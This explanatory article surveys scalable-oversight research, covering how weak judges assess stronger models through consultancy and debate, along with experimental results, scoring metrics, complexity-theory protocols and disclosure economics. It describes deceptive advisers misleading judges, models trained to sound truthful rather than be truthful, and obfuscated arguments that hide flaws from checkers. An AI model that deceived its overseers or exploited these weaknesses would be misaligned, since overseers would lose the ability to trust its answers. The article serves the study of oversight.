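# How a weak judge can get reliable answers from a stronger model it cannot trust

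## The weak judge's problem and the basic procedures

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research on supervising AI systems that are better at a task than their supervisors. In the basic case, a strong model gives an answer, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, has to decide whether the answer is right. The judge cannot reliably work this out alone, and the strong model may be mistaken or deceptive.

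Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, set up a small version of this situation at New York University. Judges chose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story that they had not read and could not open. The stories averaged about 28,000 characters. The advisers had read the story, and any of them might be arguing for the wrong answer. In most sessions the advisers were people, many of them from the university's debating team, and in the rest the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.

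Such a judge can do little better than guess without the advisers. Before any argument, the judges put each answer's chance of being correct between 45% and 55% in 91% of the debates. The loss from ignoring advice is larger outside the laboratory. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023) gives the example of asking a model for candidate drugs against a new disease. The model might combine the relevant information better than any person could, and someone who refuses to consult it loses that benefit.

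Believing the model outright is no better. Companies commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate answers and training pushes the model towards highly rated ones. Michael and colleagues point out that if the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, RLHF trains a model to sound truthful, whether or not it is. A more capable adviser can make matters worse. *Confirmation bias* (2025) recounts a finding from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) that as a lone adviser got stronger, judges agreed with it more often and became less accurate.

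*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) distinguishes two uses of the judge's verdict. It can be a training signal, meant to make honesty the model's best strategy, or a check that catches false statements while the model is in use. The same procedures work for both, but a bad verdict in training does lasting damage because the model learns from it.

### The procedures

In the judge-alone baseline, the judge gets only the question and the candidate answers. Khan and colleagues call this judge "naive". For questions about a text, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also measure the judge's accuracy after it has read the whole text (*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, 2024). Help from a strong model should raise the judge's accuracy from the baseline towards the level it reaches with the full text.

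Consultancy adds one strong model, the consultant, with no opponent. In Michael and colleagues' version, the consultant must defend one of two answers, chosen at random with equal odds. The consultant writes up to 1,500 characters a turn, including up to 500 characters of quotations from the story, which the software highlights to show they are verbatim. The judge replies with questions and a current probability for each answer, and decides when to end the exchange. The judge therefore sees both answers, but only the case for one of them and the passages the consultant chose to quote. Kenton and colleagues run every question twice, once with the consultant on each side. Researchers dispute whether a consultant forced to defend wrong answers half the time makes a fair baseline.

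In open consultancy the model defends the answer it chose itself. Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, describes the training version in three steps:

1. The strong model picks a side.
2. It writes a justification for that side.
3. The judge reads the side and the justification and estimates how likely the side is to be correct, and that estimate becomes the model's reward.

After training, the answer is whatever the model picks. The judge sees one answer and one case for it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares the judge in a consultancy to a chatbot user deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

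In debate with assigned sides, which descends from a 2018 proposal by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, two equally capable debaters each argue for one of the two answers. In Michael and colleagues' version, the judge first records a starting probability. Both debaters then write opening statements without seeing each other's. After that, the judge, debater A and debater B take turns. Each debater gets 750 characters of text and up to 250 of quotation, so that the two together have the same space as one consultant. The judge can stop at any point or accept a small penalty for another round. The judge sees a case for each answer, each side's replies to the other, and evidence selected by two parties with opposite interests.

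Other versions fix the number of rounds and drop the judge's questions. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) has both debaters write at the same time in every round, because earlier work found that judges can favour whoever speaks second. It also presents each debate in both orders. Kenton and colleagues add "open debate", in which one debater defends the answer it would have given anyway and the other must argue against that answer.

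Proposer-critic debate is about one proposed solution instead of two ready-made answers. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a proposer writes a solution, such as a computer program, and a critic reads it and says whether it agrees and why. The two then speak in simultaneous rounds, and neither may switch position. The judge sees the problem, the solution and both sets of speeches, then marks the solution correct or incorrect. Unlike a debater with an assigned side, the critic can agree with a solution it thinks is right. The judge can also reject the only solution offered.

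This format needs its own baseline, because a strong model's solution gives the judge more information than the problem alone, even if nobody argues for it. In an earlier post from February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako therefore included a condition in which the judge sees the proposed solutions but no speeches, so any gain over that condition has to come from the arguments.

Machine-learning researchers also use "debate" for a different procedure, multi-agent debate, in which several models discuss a question in turn and then settle it by majority vote. The aim is a better answer from the group, and no weaker party has to be convinced. Kenton and colleagues cite a 2023 result that, on reasoning tasks, such discussions do no better than a majority vote without discussion over the same number of model responses. Neither that result nor the successes of group discussion is evidence about whether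 a weak judge can tell who is right.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tests a procedure in between, in which two models work through their disagreement together, step by step, and a judge still decides. It beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judge, but lost by 3.7% and 2.8% with two stronger judges. Those figures come from a single pair of models. The procedure also depends on both models being willing to cooperate honestly, because when they agree, the judge has no opponent to point out what both left out.

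### When an argument counts as evidence

In any of these exchanges, an argument is evidence for a claim only to the extent that it is more likely to persuade the judge when the claim is true than when it is false. If the model could have argued equally well for the opposite answer, its argument should not change the judge's confidence, however strong it seems.

Bayes' rule puts a number on this. Let *p* be the judge's starting probability that the answer is right, *a* the chance that the argument persuades if the answer is right, and *b* the chance that it persuades if the answer is wrong. Once persuaded, the judge should believe the answer with probability

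*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

The numbers below are invented. Each case starts from an even prior, *p* = 50%.

| Invented case | Persuades when right (*a*) | Persuades when wrong (*b*) | Chance that a persuasive answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone adviser | 80% | 70% | 53% |
| Critic exposes wrong answers | 80% | 30% | 73% |
| Critic also damages right answers | 50% | 30% | 62.5% |
| Critic damages both in equal proportion | 40% | 35% | 53% |

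The lone adviser convinces the judge three times out of four but moves the judge's justified belief by only three points. A critic who cuts *b* to 30% without changing *a* brings that belief to 73%. In the last row, the critic makes the judge far more sceptical but no better informed, because the ratio of *a* to *b* stays the same. A critic helps when its objections weaken wrong answers more than right ones.

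In practice, *b* can be high. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, dishonest human consultants deceived their judges 40% of the time. Kenton and colleagues found that AI judges in open consultancy were equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. On questions where judge and consultant had the same material, the consultant chose correctly 84% of the time. If the judge approves the wrong 16% just as readily, an approved answer is still right with probability 84%, so the judge's approval adds no information.

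Roger states the condition for one-sided argument in similar terms. If the model knows how convincing the best case for each answer is, and training rewards it for convincing the judge, it will choose the correct answer exactly when the best case for that answer is the more convincing one, even if it would rather mislead. When the two cases are equally convincing, a model that wants to give the wrong answer can do so without losing reward.

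A commenter on Roger's post objected that convincingness is not a fixed property of an argument. A model can write a plausible proof that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a non-expert who reads only one of them may well accept it. In a debate, the judge compares the two, so their chances of winning must add up to 100%. In consultancy, the chances can add up to more (for example, 80% and 70%). Roger replied that interaction between arguments often matters, but that when it starts to matter, and for which tasks, is an empirical question. The objection seems right about why comparison can help, though comparison does not guarantee that the judge will pick the correct proof.

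### What the strong model has that the judge lacks

Experiments put the judge at a disadvantage in two ways. With an information gap, the strong model has seen evidence that the judge has not, as with the hidden story. With a capability gap, both see the same material, but the strong model reasons about it better. *NYU code debates update postmortem* describes a capability gap in which human judges with no programming experience decided which of two outputs a function would produce, while language models argued over the answer.

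With an information gap, a good result may come partly from the debaters giving the judge the missing text. Bowman notes that a long enough debate about a story would end up quoting all of it, and the judge could then ignore the debaters and read the story. Michael and colleagues guard against this by penalizing extra rounds, and their human debates revealed 3.5% of the story on average. With a capability gap, the judge can already see everything, so an argument has to help the judge check what is already there, such as a line of code that fails on one particular input. Kenton and colleagues expect the long-run gap between people and superhuman systems to include reasoning and creativity as well as knowledge. If they are right, a test with hidden text covers only part of the problem.

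A gap in capability is also harder to measure than one created by hiding a document. Elasky and colleagues measure it by having each model solve the problems alone. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, the debater in one pairing solved 62.5% and its judge 12.5%. On programming problems, the debater in another pairing solved 73.7% and its judge 65.2%. Carro and colleagues use general benchmark rankings to establish that their debater, Claude Opus 4.5, is more capable than their AI judges, and they recruit people without expertise in the topics as human judges. Rankings cover a broad range of abilities, including persuasion, but do not show how far apart two models are on the questions being debated.

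### Testing and scoring the judge

All of these experiments need questions whose answers the experimenters know, although the method is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows. The usual workaround is sandwiching, which Kenton and colleagues trace to a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra and a 2022 paper by Samuel Bowman and colleagues. The model's ability lies between that of a weaker group of people and that of a stronger group. The weaker group uses the model's help, and researchers check whether it reaches the stronger group's level. Michael explains in *Empirical Progress on Debate* (2024) that if a procedure raises non-experts to expert performance, that is evidence that experts using the same procedure would get reliable answers they could not reach alone. This argument by analogy would fail if experts have blind spots that show only on harder questions.

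Most studies simplify the design by replacing the expert group with an answer key, and many replace the non-experts with weak models to save money. Bowman's talk describes a question set suited to the full design. People with doctoral-level training wrote the questions, which cover biology, chemistry and physics. Other specialists in the same subfield can answer them, but scientists from other fields do poorly even after searching the web for half an hour or more.

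The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, but it means little without the judge's accuracy before the debate. In one of Carro and colleagues' conditions, GPT-5.2 as judge was right 84.85% of the time before reading debates and 90.4% of the time after. They get the earlier figure by asking each judge for an answer and a confidence rating from 0 to 100 before it reads the debate, and they ask again afterwards.

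Accuracy can also reward a judge for accepting every answer. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 90 of them right. A judge who accepts them all is 90% accurate. A judge with the helpful critic from the invented table accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, so it accepts 72 right answers and 3 wrong ones, refuses 18 right answers and 7 wrong ones, and is 79% accurate. The second judge is less accurate but lets through three wrong answers instead of ten. In the discussion under Roger's post, Julian Michael gave a related reason for even odds, which is that if the model is already right 90% of the time, a judge can defer to it completely and score 90% without supervising anything.

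For this reason, some studies separately report the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. This rate is 100% for the judge who accepts everything and 30% for the judge with the critic. Elasky and colleagues argue that accepting a wrong answer does more harm in training than rejecting a right one, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

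They summarise both errors with macro-F1. For a class of answers, F1 equals 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*), where *TP* is the number of answers in the class that the judge labels correctly, *FP* is the number it wrongly puts in the class, and *FN* is the number it misses. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 for correct answers and the F1 for incorrect ones. The judge who accepts everything gets 0.95 on correct answers and 0 on incorrect ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.47. The judge with the critic gets 0.87 and 0.40, for a macro-F1 of 0.64, so it ranks higher on this measure despite its lower accuracy.

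A judge is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that verdicts it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. To calculate the expected calibration error, researchers group verdicts with similar confidence, find the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average those differences, weighted by the number of verdicts in each group. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, this error was 0.11 for final verdicts in human debates and 0.17 in human consultancies.

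The scoring rule also rewarded judges for reporting their true confidence. A judge received the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. Before that penalty, a judge who stays at 50% scores −1, while one who says 90% scores −0.15 if right and −3.32 if wrong, so overstating confidence lowers the expected score. A judge who has not seen a complete case for either answer can therefore stay near 50%. Bowman regards this as a proper outcome and would accept many unresolved debates if the resolved ones were reliable. After months of practice, the judges in this experiment were still confidently wrong on 6% or 7% of questions.

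## What theory says a limited judge can learn from competing experts

A debate helps only if true claims win more often than false ones, which an ordinary argument doesn't guarantee. Theorists have therefore looked for rules under which the honest side always wins, and asked how hard a question a limited judge could settle under those rules. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, gave the first answer for AI. They support it mainly with an analogy from computational complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them, and also with one small experiment on images of digits.

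### From checking a proof to judging a debate

In the analogy, a computer program replaces the human judge. The program runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square. Complexity theorists use the name P for the yes-or-no problems that such a program can solve alone.

The program can settle more questions if someone gives it a proof. For example, finding a factor of a very large number may be hard, but checking a proposed factor takes one division. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have a short proof that a polynomial-time program can check. Irving and colleagues compare NP to training a model on human ratings. The model may find answers that people could not, but people must be able to recognise a good answer.

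Other questions seem to have no short proof. One example is whether the first player can force a win in Go when the number of moves is limited. Naming a good opening move proves little, because its value depends on every possible reply, every answer to each reply, and so on to the end of the game. A written strategy covering all of these would be exponentially long. A program could still find the answer with modest memory by exploring one line of play at a time and reusing the same memory for each. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains NP, and most theorists believe it is larger, though nobody has proved this.

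Two strong Go players can show a weak judge whether the first player has a forced win by playing the game. If there is a forced win and both play perfectly, the first player wins. The judge only has to know the rules and count the score.

Irving and colleagues extend this idea to the whole of PSPACE. Suppose one debater, Alice, makes a statement *x* about a question *q*, the other, Bob, replies with *y*, and the judge applies a test *H* to all three. Alice can win if some *x* passes the test whatever Bob replies, written ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*). Each further turn adds another "there is" (∃) or "for every" (∀). Every problem in PSPACE can take this form with a polynomial number of turns, a textbook result long before 2018. So for every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge with which optimal play produces the right answer.

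The judge saves effort because a debate follows only one line of argument. In an example from the 2018 paper, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. The judge prefers Bali until Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, then returns to Bali when Bob replies that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The debaters don't list every consideration about beaches, weather and flights. The debate has to continue until one side has no reply left, because a judge who stopped as soon as they felt sure might have chosen Alaska. A debater who switches to a new answer halfway, such as Hawaii, concedes the original point and loses.

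### A million numbers in twenty rounds

Irving and colleagues illustrate the mechanism by counting prime numbers, but it works the same way for a plain sum. Alice claims to know the total of a list of 1,048,576 (2^20) numbers, and Bob says her total is wrong. The judge can look up any number on the list but doesn't have time to add them all.

Alice must state a total for each half of the list, and the judge checks that the two add up to her overall figure. Bob then chooses the half he disputes. Alice splits that half in the same way and Bob chooses again, halving the disputed part each round. After 20 rounds only one number is left. The judge looks it up, and Alice wins if it matches the figure she gave for it.

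With eight numbers, the same procedure takes three rounds. Suppose the list is 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, which adds up to 31, and Alice claims 33.

| Round | Claim in dispute | Alice's split | True split | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All eight numbers total 33 | 9 + 24 | 9 + 22 | The last four |
| 2 | The last four total 24 | 14 + 10 | 14 + 8 | The last two |
| 3 | The last two total 10 | 2 + 8 | 2 + 6 | The last number |

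The judge looks up the last number, finds 6 instead of 8, and decides for Bob.

Alice cannot avoid this, because if her total is false and her two halves add up to it, at least one half is false too. She can move or spread the error, but the errors in the individual numbers must still add up to 2. Bob knows the true sums, so he can follow a false figure down to a single false number. If Alice's total had been right, she could have given correct figures in every round, and the judge would have found a correct number wherever Bob led the dispute. The honest debater therefore has a winning strategy in both cases.

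For the full list, the judge performs 20 additions and one look-up, with Bob pointing out where to look. Without Bob, the judge could check a number at random, but would find the error only about once in a million tries if Alice had put all of it into one number.

The argument needs a claim that splits into parts. If the whole is false, at least one part must be false, and the judge must be able to check that the parts fit together. Sums have this property, but a forecast or a moral judgement may not. Bob must know which half is wrong, so here he has to do the addition himself. He must also want to win, because if he disputes a correct half, Alice can defend it truthfully and her false total survives. The judge must get the last look-up right, since a mistake there reverses the result. The debaters must also be unable to alter the list. Irving and colleagues give the example of a coin flip,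 which nobody can usefully debate if the coin stays hidden.

The theorem also assumes optimal play. Irving and colleagues base their hopes for real debates on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they treat whether this is true in any given setting as an empirical question. Even when the rewards favour honesty in theory, training may not produce it. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models on a later protocol, and the models learned uninformative strategies. The 2018 paper offers the complexity results only as analogies, since nobody expects trained models to solve every problem in PSPACE. If the analogy holds, though, the judge's weakness does not by itself limit which questions a debate can settle.

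### Why one expert is not enough

The judge can also find Alice's false figure without Bob, at least when the numbers come from a suitable formula. In an interactive proof, a limited verifier questions one powerful but untrusted prover and catches lies by choosing some questions at random. Building on work by several others, Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that interactive proofs can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE, a result written as IP = PSPACE. A single untrusted expert therefore seems as useful as two opposed ones.

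The sum-check protocol, which that proof uses, resembles the halving debate. Suppose a polynomial *g* with 20 variables generates the list. Each way of setting the variables to 0 or 1 gives one number on the list, so the list has 2²⁰ numbers. The polynomial can also be evaluated at other inputs, such as 7 or 5,012, but these don't correspond to any entry on the list. All arithmetic is modulo a large prime, so there are only finitely many possible values.

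1. Alice states a total and sends a polynomial *h* in the first variable alone, which is supposed to give the sum of *g* over all 0-or-1 settings of the other variables.
2. The judge checks that *h*(0) + *h*(1) equals the stated total. These two values are Alice's totals for the two halves of the list.
3. Where Bob would have chosen a half, the judge picks a random value *r* and asks Alice to defend *h*(*r*) as the next total.
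4. They repeat this for the remaining variables, and at the end the judge evaluates *g* once, at the 20 random values.

If the stated total is false, Alice has to send a false polynomial to pass the check in step 2. Two different polynomials of degree at most 2 agree at no more than two points, so Alice's polynomial is almost certainly wrong at a random *r*. She then has another false total to defend in the next round. If each variable appears in *g* with degree at most 2 and the judge chooses *r* from a billion values, the chance that a false total passes all 20 rounds is at most 40 in a billion.

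The last step fails if the list consists of human judgements. Suppose entry 5 is a lawyer's verdict on clause 5 of a contract. No known formula produces these verdicts, and the judge cannot ask the lawyer about a random point that matches no clause. The lawyer is what computer scientists call an "oracle", a source that answers questions without revealing how. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that IP = PSPACE is false in general once computations may consult an oracle. The halving debate still works because its judge asks only about a real entry.

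*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no interactive proof with a single prover can work for all computations with an oracle. The difficult computations depend on every one of a large number of unpredictable answers from the oracle. An example would be computing whether a million human verdicts contain an odd number of "yes" answers. One false verdict changes the result, so without a competing prover to point it out, the judge would have to check them all.

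Chen and colleagues would still prefer to do without the second expert because, they argue, debate needs two models with equal abilities and the right incentives, one of which tells the truth. They found two situations in which a single prover is enough even with an oracle. In one, the oracle is a low-degree polynomial that the verifier consults only once. A database can be converted into such an oracle, but there is no obvious way to convert a person's judgement.

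The other situation is a robust computation, whose result stays the same if a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. The verifier can rely on spot checks. If the prover has to falsify at least 1% of the answers to change the result, and does so, a random sample of 300 answers will include a false one about 95% of the time. The rest of the protocol stops the prover from misreporting which questions the computation sends to the oracle. In one version, the verifier asks the oracle a number of questions proportional to 1/*ε*, where *ε* is the fraction of answers that can change without affecting the result. That version is secure only against provers that run in polynomial time.

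Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement when people supply the answers, because people make mistakes and a conclusion that one mistake could overturn means little. They suggest asking several people each question and taking the majority answer.

That suits an average rating better than a contract, where one bad clause can cause a large loss. If several people read each of 1,000 clauses, wrong answers from about half the readers of a single clause can change the verdict on the whole contract, even though they make up only about one in 2,000 answers. A spot check would need to sample thousands of answers to find them reliably, which is more work than having one person read every clause.

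### Doubly-efficient debate

Under the 2018 theorem, the honest debater may need an exponential amount of computation to play optimally. No real model can do that much, so a dishonest model whose strategy needs less could win. The theorem's method for checking a long simulation also fails if the simulation involves chance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed "doubly efficient" debates, which limit the work of both the honest debater and the judge. The honest debater can win with little more work than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the judge does far less work than either debater.

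The simplest of their protocols is for a computation of *T* steps, some of which call for a human judgement:

1. Alice writes out the complete record of the computation, predicting the human answers where it needs them.
2. Bob names one step that he considers wrong, along with the earlier entries it depends on.
3. The judge reads only those entries and checks that step, asking a person if the step is a human judgement. Alice wins if the step is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

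If Alice's final answer is false, at least one step in her record is wrong, and Bob can find it by doing the computation himself. If every step is right, no objection succeeds. Each honest debater needs time proportional to *T* log *T*. The judge needs time proportional to *l* log *T*, where *l* is the length of one question to a person, and the number of human judgements does not grow with *T*. For a legal contract, human raters would see a fixed number of sentences, however long the contract was.

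The protocol relies on what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call cross-examination. The judge may consult selected parts of the record without reading the rest, and the participants may question separate copies of a debater, which cannot see each other's answers. Without cross-examination, the debaters can instead use the halving method on the computation's intermediate states. The judge must then read about log *T* of these states, so its work also grows with the memory the computation uses.

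People do not always give the same answer to the same question, so a second protocol treats each human judgement as a probability. In the paper's example, a model reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn must exclude studies with clear methodological flaws. Alice says that a person would find a clear flaw in a certain study with probability 3/4. If Bob objects, human raters examine the study, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 3/4. If Bob doesn't object, the debaters randomly decide whether to mark the study as flawed, with a 3/4 chance that they do. Each contributes a random number, so neither controls the outcome.

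Alice could change the final result by misstating every probability by an amount too small for the raters to detect. Suppose a contract passes only if each of its 1,000 clauses passes. If the true chance for each clause is 100% and Alice states 99.9%, the calculated chance that the whole contract passes falls to 37%.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume a limit, *K*, on how sensitive the computation is. If no answer's probability changes by more than some amount, the probability of the final result can change by at most *K* times that amount. The number of human judgements grows with *K*². For a computation of *T* steps, *K* can be as large as some multiple of *T*, but the protocol saves human effort only if *K* is well below the square root of *T*.

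Redesigning the task can sometimes reduce this sensitivity. If three people read each clause and the majority decides, and each reading has a 99.9% chance of passing the clause, the whole contract has a 99.7% chance of passing. Repeated readings help here because the errors are small and spread over all the clauses. They did not help with the spot checks, where the false answers could all concern one clause.

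Under these conditions the judge accepts a correct claim with probability at least 3/5 and an incorrect one with probability at most 2/5, and repeating the debate widens the gap. The number of judgements does not depend on the length of the computation, but it can be large. With *K* = 1, the published protocol has the judge test Alice's probability to within 1/600, and its formula gives about 20 million samples of the one disputed judgement. A version that the researchers checked with the proof software Lean uses different constants, and a sharper analysis could presumably reduce the number. The result is more useful for understanding how the number of judgements scales than for planning how many raters to hire.

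Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cover the case in which the model proposes its own solution and then argues for it. Their guarantee requires an argument that people could have checked in full, given enough time. It therefore covers less than PSPACE, which includes computations with exponentially long records. It also leaves out obfuscated arguments, in which the honest debater cannot find the faulty step.

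The protocols require debaters that predict human answers very accurately. During training, the models use these predictions instead of real answers, so people are needed only for the judge's checks. Once the models are in use, no person checks anything, and users accept Alice's output unless Bob objects. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if the human judgements are wrong on some questions.

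### How much of the transcript the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's work by how many bits of the question and the debate the judge must read. It defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits that is always enough for a correct decision. Its main theorem is that, for questions of *n* bits, the problems debate can settle with the judge reading a number of bits proportional to log *n* are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class extends PSPACE by allowing the judge a fixed hint of polynomial length for each question length.

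A judge who reads only a logarithmic number of bits can therefore settle every problem that a polynomial-time judge could settle by reading the whole debate. The proof applies cross-examination to the judge's own calculation. After an ordinary debate, Alice writes down every intermediate value in the calculation the judge would have made, and Bob points to one value that does not follow from its inputs. The real judge reads Bob's pointer and checks that one operation. If the calculation takes *m* elementary operations, the pointer is log₂ *m* bits long, and the judge reads three more bits to check the operation.

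For a question of a million bits, the paper puts the number the judge must read at around 20, however complex the problem. This is the minimum for any question whose answer depends on every bit, because a judge who reads fewer than log₂ *n* bits cannot reach all *n* of them even across all possible debates. The upper limit depends on how many operations the judge's calculation takes. For a trillion operations, it is 43 bits. Judges who choose at random which bits to read, and may err a third of the time, can go at most about three bits below the minimum.

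These numbers are for debaters with unlimited computing power, so the theorem does not protect an honest debater with limited resources the way doubly-efficient debate does. The debaters also need to know the judge's calculation exactly, which would be impossible if the judge were a person or a large language model. The judge's final check is a single logical operation, whereas a person would have to understand a passage and perhaps weigh values. *Debate is efficient with your time* lists all of these as open problems, along with whether debates between real language models show the same growth.

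### When experts can withhold evidence but cannot forge it

The judges in these theorems can always check the last disputed item. Economists have studied cases where the judge can check nothing, and cases where experts can choose which evidence to show.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses claims that the listener cannot verify, which economists call cheap talk. An informed sender reports to a receiver, who knows the sender's interests and acts on the report. In equilibrium, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

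Suppose a project's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and an adviser wants the judge's estimate to be 10 points too high. The judge cannot believe exact reports, because the adviser would add 10 to each. The most informative reports the judge can believe are "below 30" and "30 or above", which lead to estimates of 15 and 65. If the true quality is exactly 30, the adviser would like an estimate of 40. Both estimates miss that by 25 points, so the adviser has no reason to misreport. If the adviser wants to exaggerate by only one point, the judge can believe reports that divide the scale into as many as seven ranges. At 25 points or more, the adviser's reports carry no information.

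A debater with an assigned side is even more biased, so its bare assertion that its answer is right carries no information either. The judge can learn only from what it can check, such as a verified quotation or a step in a calculation.

Economists use the term verifiable disclosure when people can withhold information but cannot lie (*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*). *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a salesman who shows a customer a chart on which one furnace has lower lifetime costs. The chart may be accurate, but the customer should wonder what the salesman has left out.

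Suppose a furnace is equally likely to be worth $1,000, $2,000, $3,000 or $4,000 to the buyer. The seller has a test report that gives the true value and can show it or withhold it. The buyer pays what the furnace seems to be worth. A trusting buyer who sees no report pays the average, $2,500. A sceptical buyer asks why the seller withheld the report. Sellers of furnaces worth $3,000 or $4,000 would show it to get more than the average, so a withheld report means the furnace is worth $1,000 or $2,000, which average $1,500. But then a seller whose furnace is worth $2,000 would also show the report, to get $2,000 rather than $1,500, so a withheld report must mean the furnace is worth $1,000.

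| True value | Trusting buyer, seller alone | Sceptical buyer, seller alone | Trusting buyer, seller and opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The last column adds an opponent who has the same report and wants a low price. The opponent shows the report when the value is 1 or 2, and the seller shows it when the value is 3 or 4. The trusting buyer therefore always sees the report and pays the right price without having to interpret anyone's silence.

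Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, derive the general form of this pattern. A sophisticated decision-maker who is well informed, including about the parties' interests, may not need competition. For other decision-makers, competition is not generally enough, but sufficiently opposed interests can reduce or even remove the need for sophistication and prior knowledge. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's summary, all information comes out if, whatever the truth is, some sender wants it known. A second seller who also profits from a high price would not meet this condition, and the trusting buyer would still pay 2.5 for the worst furnace. A debate between two opposed answers meets it if the debater with the right answer has evidence to show.

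Scepticism works less well if the seller may have nothing to show. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* considers a seller whose test is sometimes inconclusive, so one with bad results can stay silent and pass for one with no results. If only half of sellers in the furnace example have a report, even a sceptical buyer should pay about 2.17 when no report appears, and a seller who hides a report of 1 gets more than twice what the furnace is worth. An opponent with access to the same reports would show the bad ones, but would also have nothing to show when no report exists.

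A judge may also not know what to ask for. *Strategic Argumentation* describes an investor who does not know how many features of an investment matter, so cannot tell when the adviser has left one out, such as a tax break. The judges who had not read the science-fiction story were in a similar position, so an opponent who had read it should especially help them.

However, *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* identifies conditions under which more competition leads senders to reveal less evidence. The example also assumes that the trusting buyer reads the test report correctly. The buyer fails only to draw conclusions from silence, and an opponent makes up for that. When the experts reason better than the judge does, the judge can misread the report itself. Opposed interests then ensure that the evidence appears, but not that the judge understands it.

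## Theoretical limits: flaws nobody can locate and judges who err

The protocols described so far assume that an honest debater can find the faulty step in a wrong argument, and that the judge decides that step correctly once the debate reaches it. But a flaw can be too well hidden for anyone to find, and a judge can make the same mistake every time a certain question comes up.

### Knowing an argument is wrong without knowing where

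Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported the first problem in 2020, after experiments at OpenAI in which people debated physics questions. One debater supported an answer with smaller claims, the opponent chose one to attack, and the debate continued on that claim. Dishonest debaters found they could defend a wrong answer with a long chain of plausible steps. Their opponents often knew the answer was wrong, for example because they had solved the problem another way, but couldn't say which step was flawed. Barnes and Christiano called these obfuscated arguments. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues note in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) that the tactic emerged without anyone designing it, and they suspect that training would lead models to it in some settings.

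Suppose a wrong argument has 100 steps, exactly one of them is false, and nobody knows which. Each step is correctly rated 99% credible, because it has a 1-in-100 chance of being the false one. A judge who checks one step finds the flaw 1% of the time. The other 99% of the time, the check seems to support the dishonest debater.

If each of the 100 steps has a 99% chance of being correct, the chance that all of them are correct can be anywhere from 0 to 99%, depending on how the possible errors are related. If the steps are independent, the judge can multiply the probabilities to get 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the argument deserves doubt even though every step looks nearly certain.

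| Relation between the possible errors | Chance that all 100 steps hold |
|---|---|
| Exactly one step is false | 0% |
| Each step is false or true independently | 37% |
| All the steps are true or all are false | 99% |

A judge who distrusted every long argument would avoid being fooled, but would also reject sound ones. A correct proof with 100 steps, each of which a non-expert finds 99% credible, looks the same to that judge as the obfuscated argument.

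Brown-Cohen and colleagues repeat an example from Barnes in which the honest debater is certain that a flaw exists but cannot locate it. Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is actually the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none contains a factor. Bob can run the Miller–Rabin test, a fast calculation that can show a number is not prime without revealing its factors, so he knows that at least one of Alice's ten statements is false. To find out which, he would have to factor the number, and the RSA encryption system is secure only because nobody knows how to do that efficiently. If he guesses a range, Alice divides it into ten smaller ones, and he has to guess again. His chance of picking a range that contains a factor in all of the first six rounds is one in a million.

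For this question, the judge could run the same test and skip the debate. The problem is serious when the judge cannot check Bob's reason for disbelief, such as long experience with similar questions.

Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem, but only because Alice writes everything out. For a large software change, she would have to document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. That loses much of the efficiency that made debate attractive, since the debaters can no longer expand only the part they disagree about.

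### Prover-estimator debate

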